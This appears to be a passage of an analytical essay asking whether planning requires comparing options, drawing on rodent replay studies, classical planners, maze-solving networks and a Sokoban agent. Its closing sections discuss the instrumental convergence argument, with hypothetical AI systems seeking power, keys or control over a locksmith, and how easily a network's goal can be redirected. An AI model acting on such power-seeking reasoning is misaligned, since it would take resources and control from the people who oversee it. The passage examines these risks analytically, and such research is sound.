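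Neurons in the hippocampus sometimes replay paths through a maze while a rat is awake, as if the rat were considering its routes. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of rodent studies, finds only marginal evidence that this replay supports decisions as they happen, and better evidence that it helps the animal learn for later. That would make replay closer to background planning than to a comparison at the moment of choice.

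Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024), in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, adopt Mattar and Lengyel's definition, and their network shows how much the definition allows. The network learns a list of numbers for each situation and each action, such that adding an action's list to the present situation's list roughly predicts the next situation. If s is the present situation, s* the goal and v(a) the list for action a, the score of the action is

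u(a) = (s* - s) · v(a)

An action's score is high when it points towards the goal, and a winner-take-all step picks the available action with the highest score. On abstract graphs, the network's routes were almost as good as those found by Dijkstra's algorithm and A\*, although it never works out a complete path. It compares options at every move but has no plan in the sense of a sequence of future actions. Bush and colleagues' three conditions would exclude it, because the first requires the agent to form plans.

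### Planners that build a single plan

Classical AI planning requires a planner to find a plan that works, but doesn't require it to consider and reject others. As IEEE, the engineering society, describes the problem, a planner receives a set of states, a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions with their preconditions and effects. It must return an ordered sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. It can search forwards from the start or backwards from the goal.

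Working backwards, a program can solve the eight-cell maze with f-b open without comparing its two routes:

```
S - a - x - b - G
    |       |
    c - d - f
```

Only b leads to G, so the program first makes b its subgoal. Both x and f lead to b. If x comes first in the program's list, it continues to a and S and returns S-a-x-b-G. If f comes first, it continues through d, c and a, and returns the 6-move route. It measures neither route. When a branch runs out, the program goes back and tries the next one, but it does so because the branch failed a fixed standard, not because it compared the two branches.

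It would be odd to deny that this program plans, since it does exactly what the field of automated planning set out to do. Many classical planners, including A\*, do compare options, and a program asked for an optimal plan must somehow take plan quality into account. This shows that comparison helps a planner find good plans, but it doesn't show that planning requires comparison.

Mazes with only one route raise a similar problem. A person who works out the way through has surely planned, even though there was no second route to compare. A defender of the comparison requirement could adopt a more plausible version, in which planning requires the ability to compare options, whether or not a particular problem calls for it. The person would then qualify, because they would take the shorter route if there were two, but the backward program still would not.

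Trajectory optimisation in robotics is another example. It starts with one path and adjusts it until it stops improving, as with the relaxing path. A single run compares no options unless every small adjustment counts as a comparison. However, engineers often run the method from several starting paths and keep the best result.

### Planning as inference usually includes competition

Planning as inference seems to be another way to plan without comparing options. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* contrasts it with investigating the consequences of each action, and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) likens it to how the brain fills in the hidden part of an object. Neither description includes a rejected alternative.

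However, the models that carry out this inference contain alternatives. Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, simulated a task in which monkeys planned three cursor movements through a maze. Their model has a separate group of neurons for each of five movements at each of the three steps. In one example, where the plan was up, left, left, the groups for "up" and "down" competed at the first step, and those for "left" and "right" competed at the second. Most of the losing groups became slightly more active before they faded, while groups for impossible movements faded immediately.

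This competition might only remove moves that don't fit the goal, since Donnarumma and colleagues highlight a single shortest plan in each example. The spacetime attractor gives clearer evidence of comparison, because it settled on the shorter of two workable routes from a diffuse start. The trained networks in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* could also switch between paths. When the experimenters strongly stimulated one location on the less valuable path, the network switched to that whole path, then returned to the better one when the stimulation stopped.

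Jensen and colleagues call this planning by "recognition" and contrast it with sequential search, but the possible futures still compete, so the theory is poor evidence that planning doesn't require comparing options. Classical planners and trajectory optimisation are better evidence.

### Planning as several abilities

Perhaps "planning" covers several abilities that usually occur together. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two of them, selection and control. In selection, a system can evaluate many candidates before it commits to one, as a design program does when it tries thousands of wing shapes in simulation. In control, a system acts in the one world it has and adjusts as it goes, as a thermostat does when it regulates heating without first trying out different temperatures.

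The step-by-step solvers combine selection and control. The relaxing path settles before anyone moves, so a bad intermediate path does no harm, as in selection. But there is only one candidate plan, and the solver applies control to it, steering it towards a resting state much as a thermostat steers a room's temperature. Stöckl and colleagues' network combines the two differently, by selecting among actions at each move and steering over the journey as a whole.

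Some neuroscientists may be moving towards a plural view too. NeuroBriefs' *Planning in the Brain* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of a review by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw, reports that they treat planning as a family of processes in which mental simulation serves learning, and that simulating options and then choosing one is just one of these processes. The summary is a weak source for the review's exact position.

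Other researchers draw conclusions from behaviour without committing to a mechanism. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* claims only that people seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem, "regardless of mechanism". The participants never saw the same map twice, so they probably didn't rely on values learned from earlier attempts. Using new maps would not rule out a dead-end filler, which handles them as easily as old ones.

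Even a well-studied behavioural test for planning can mislead. In the two-step task, which Kuperwajs and colleagues review, a person's first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another. Someone who uses a model of the task should treat a reward differently when it follows a rare transition, while a simple learner without a model should not. Researchers have since argued that more sophisticated learning without a model can also produce the pattern once taken as evidence of planning. Others have argued that planning with wrong beliefs about the task can produce the opposite pattern.

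### Four possible criteria

A critic of the tests needs a criterion that includes the systems everyone accepts as planners but excludes step-by-step solvers and thermostats. Four candidates are worth checking.

#### Use of a predictive model

Under this criterion, a planner uses information about what its actions would lead to. The halving rule doesn't meet the criterion because it has no actions, and the recursive reasoners arguably don't meet it when they solve Sudokus. Maze solvers are harder to exclude, because a map of the open links already shows where each move leads.

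Requiring an explicit model that takes an action and predicts the next state would exclude the dead-end filler. It would also exclude the Sokoban agent, for which Bush and colleagues relaxed the requirement. The criterion also admits a heating controller that switches on whenever a forecast predicts frost, because the controller uses a prediction to act, even though it considers only one action.

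Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning model-based planning from scratch* that an agent can use a model to evaluate a plan but still needs a way to construct one. Their Imagination-based Planner learns to construct plans by proposing an action, evaluating it with the model, and adding the result to a record that guides later proposals. It can take a variable number of these steps before acting, so having a model doesn't determine how many proposals an agent tries.

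#### Adaptation to a changed goal

Very few of the fixed-point systems fail the test of adapting to a new goal without retraining. Bansal and colleagues' maze network corrected its route when they moved the end of the maze. The original halving rule fails because its target of 1 is part of the rule, but the version that settles on its input passes.

The criterion wrongly excludes a chess program that searches millions of positions but whose only possible goal is winning. It also includes a thermostat, which adapts as soon as someone changes the setting from 18 to 20 degrees.

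A less trivial problem is the successor representation, a table M(s, s') of how often an agent expects to visit each place s' after starting from s. With R(s') as the reward at each place, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s') R(s')

A new goal changes only R, so the agent gets new values without simulating any routes. In Jensen and colleagues' experiments, this agent handled changes of goal between trials. Yet *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* lists the successor representation among the methods that don't use planning.

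When the goal moved during a trial, the same agent failed because its table averages over time, but the spacetime attractor succeeded. A reviewer of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* pointed out that a successor representation could in principle keep separate entries for each place and time. So the test result depends both on what the agent's states record and on whether it plans.

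#### Evaluated alternatives

If planning requires evaluating at least two options, the relaxing path doesn't qualify and, as far as anyone knows, neither does any single run of a recursive reasoner that checks one grid at a time. The dead-end filler may qualify, because it evaluates every branch of the maze if finding that a branch leads nowhere counts as an evaluation.

The criterion also excludes trajectory optimisation from a single start, and it excludes the backward program whenever its first attempt succeeds. But it admits a system whose scores have no effect on its choice.

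#### Dependence on relative values

The last candidate requires the choice to depend on how the options' values relate to each other, which is the second half of the definition of comparison. This excludes the dead-end filler and the relaxing path, and probably HRM, whose answers changed when someone relabelled the digits. No other candidate separates these systems from value iteration so well. But this candidate also excludes classical planners that return the first workable plan, and trajectory optimisation from a single starting point.

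Comparing options is also too broad a test for planning. An image classifier that gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.4 answers "dog", and would answer "cat" if the scores were swapped. It has compared two options without planning anything. Restricting the options to actions doesn't help much. A temporal-difference learner, which stores a learned value for each situation or action, can pick the move with the highest value by reflex. The ResNet trained on Sokoban also scores its possible moves in its final layer, and so does the version of MuZero that acts without searching.

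The criterion excludes these systems only if it also requires the values to come from consequences the system predicts when it decides. Value iteration and the spacetime attractor satisfy this combined criterion, as does Stöckl and colleagues' network if a plan need not be an explicit sequence. The Sokoban agent is a borderline case because its winning activation partly reflects whether a route reaches the target, but not how long the route is.

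The combined criterion is the best candidate for separating systems that settle on an answer from systems that choose one. Under it, however, a program that builds one valid plan and stops would no longer count as a planner. We can avoid this result by saying that such a program plans but does not choose between plans. The critic would then have to make the weaker claim that the tests fail to detect choice, not that they fail to detect planning.

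### What the argument about instrumental goals requires

The choice of criterion matters for the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would all have reason to seek power and resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about this risk, and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, disagreed about which kind of planning is relevant to the argument.

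In Garfinkel's stricter sense, a system plans only if it can improve its decisions by thinking for longer, without further learning. A chess player can do this by imagining more continuations. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can do it when it searches, but without search it plays what its network suggests. Garfinkel accepted that a network might carry out something like a search in a single pass, which would be planning in a looser sense, but doubted that eight layers could do much searching.

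Carlsmith preferred the looser sense, in which a system plans if it runs something like simulations and these help determine its output in the right way. He took Garfinkel to require that the simulations also leave the system with a better policy, so that it could do better when it met the same problem again. But Garfinkel's chess example requires only that more thought lead to a better move. That is close to the test of extra computation, which the dead-end filler passes.

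Carlsmith argued that the looser kind of planning is enough for the instrumental argument. A newly trained system with better simulations could notice that gaining power would serve its goal, and act on this without updating its policy. Carlsmith agreed that a system that improves itself by planning is more worrying, because its behaviour can change without new data.

Neither of them makes comparing options a condition, and the argument seems to need only a system that works out what its goal requires. Suppose a goal lies behind a locked door. A program that works backwards from the goal finds that it must open the door, and therefore that it must get the key. Getting the key becomes an instrumental goal even if the program never considers a second plan.

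Comparing plans could still affect how many resources such a system seeks. A program that stops at the first workable plan has no reason to collect a spare key. One that ranks plans by their chance of success may rank a plan with a spare key higher, and one with control over the locksmith higher still. A network that plans without comparing might therefore seek the resources it needs without being pushed to seek more, though its first workable plan could be harmful.

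### Comparison and the ability to redirect a network

Comparison also matters because it might make a network easier to redirect. If a system ranks its options with a separate evaluation, changing that evaluation should change the system's goal while leaving its skills intact. If the goal is built into the update, there may be no separate part to change. In the extreme case of the halving rule that always approaches 1, changing the target means rewriting the rule.

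The eight-cell maze shows that the inference fails in both directions. Suppose that f-b is open and the goal moves from G to d. From a, the agent should now go to c, which is 1 move from the goal, instead of x, which is 3 moves away. An agent that stored its learned distances to G still has 2 for x and 4 for c, so it compares them and goes to x. The solver that recomputes its distances at every iteration settles on 3 for x and 1 for c, and goes to c. Both compare distances, but only the solver keeps the goal separate from them.

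Jensen and colleagues found the same contrast in their simulated agents. The temporal-difference learner handled a fixed goal but not one that changed between trials, because its stored values combined the reward with the layout of the environment. The successor representation keeps these two separate.

Conversely, a solver with input injection can take its goal from the input and follow a new goal without comparing options. The table gives an example of each combination.

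| | Compares options | Does not compare options |
|---|---|---|
| New goal works without retraining | Recomputed distances | Dead-end filling |
| New goal needs new learning or a new rule | Stored distances | Halving rule with a fixed target |

A system that takes its goal from the input can be given only the goals that the input can express. A maze picture can specify the walls and the two ends of the route, so a user can give a dead-end filler a new destination. The picture can't specify the longest route, or one that avoids a dangerous corridor, unless the user draws a wall across the corridor. Li and colleagues' household planner takes its task as text, so a user can give it a quite different job, whether or not it compares plans internally.

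Changing a separate evaluation can alter what counts as a good route as well as where the route should end. A large enough toll at x, for example, would turn the distance solver towards c. This does not require the evaluation to rank distant options. Marino and colleagues' robot optimiser could use new value estimates without retraining, although it does not clearly compare separate actions.

In a trained network, a separate evaluation may be harder to find than a comparison. In the Sokoban agent, the competing activations are also the plan. Overwriting them to force a particular route does not change the agent's preferences so that it chooses differently on every level. The known circuit has no single place to make that change.
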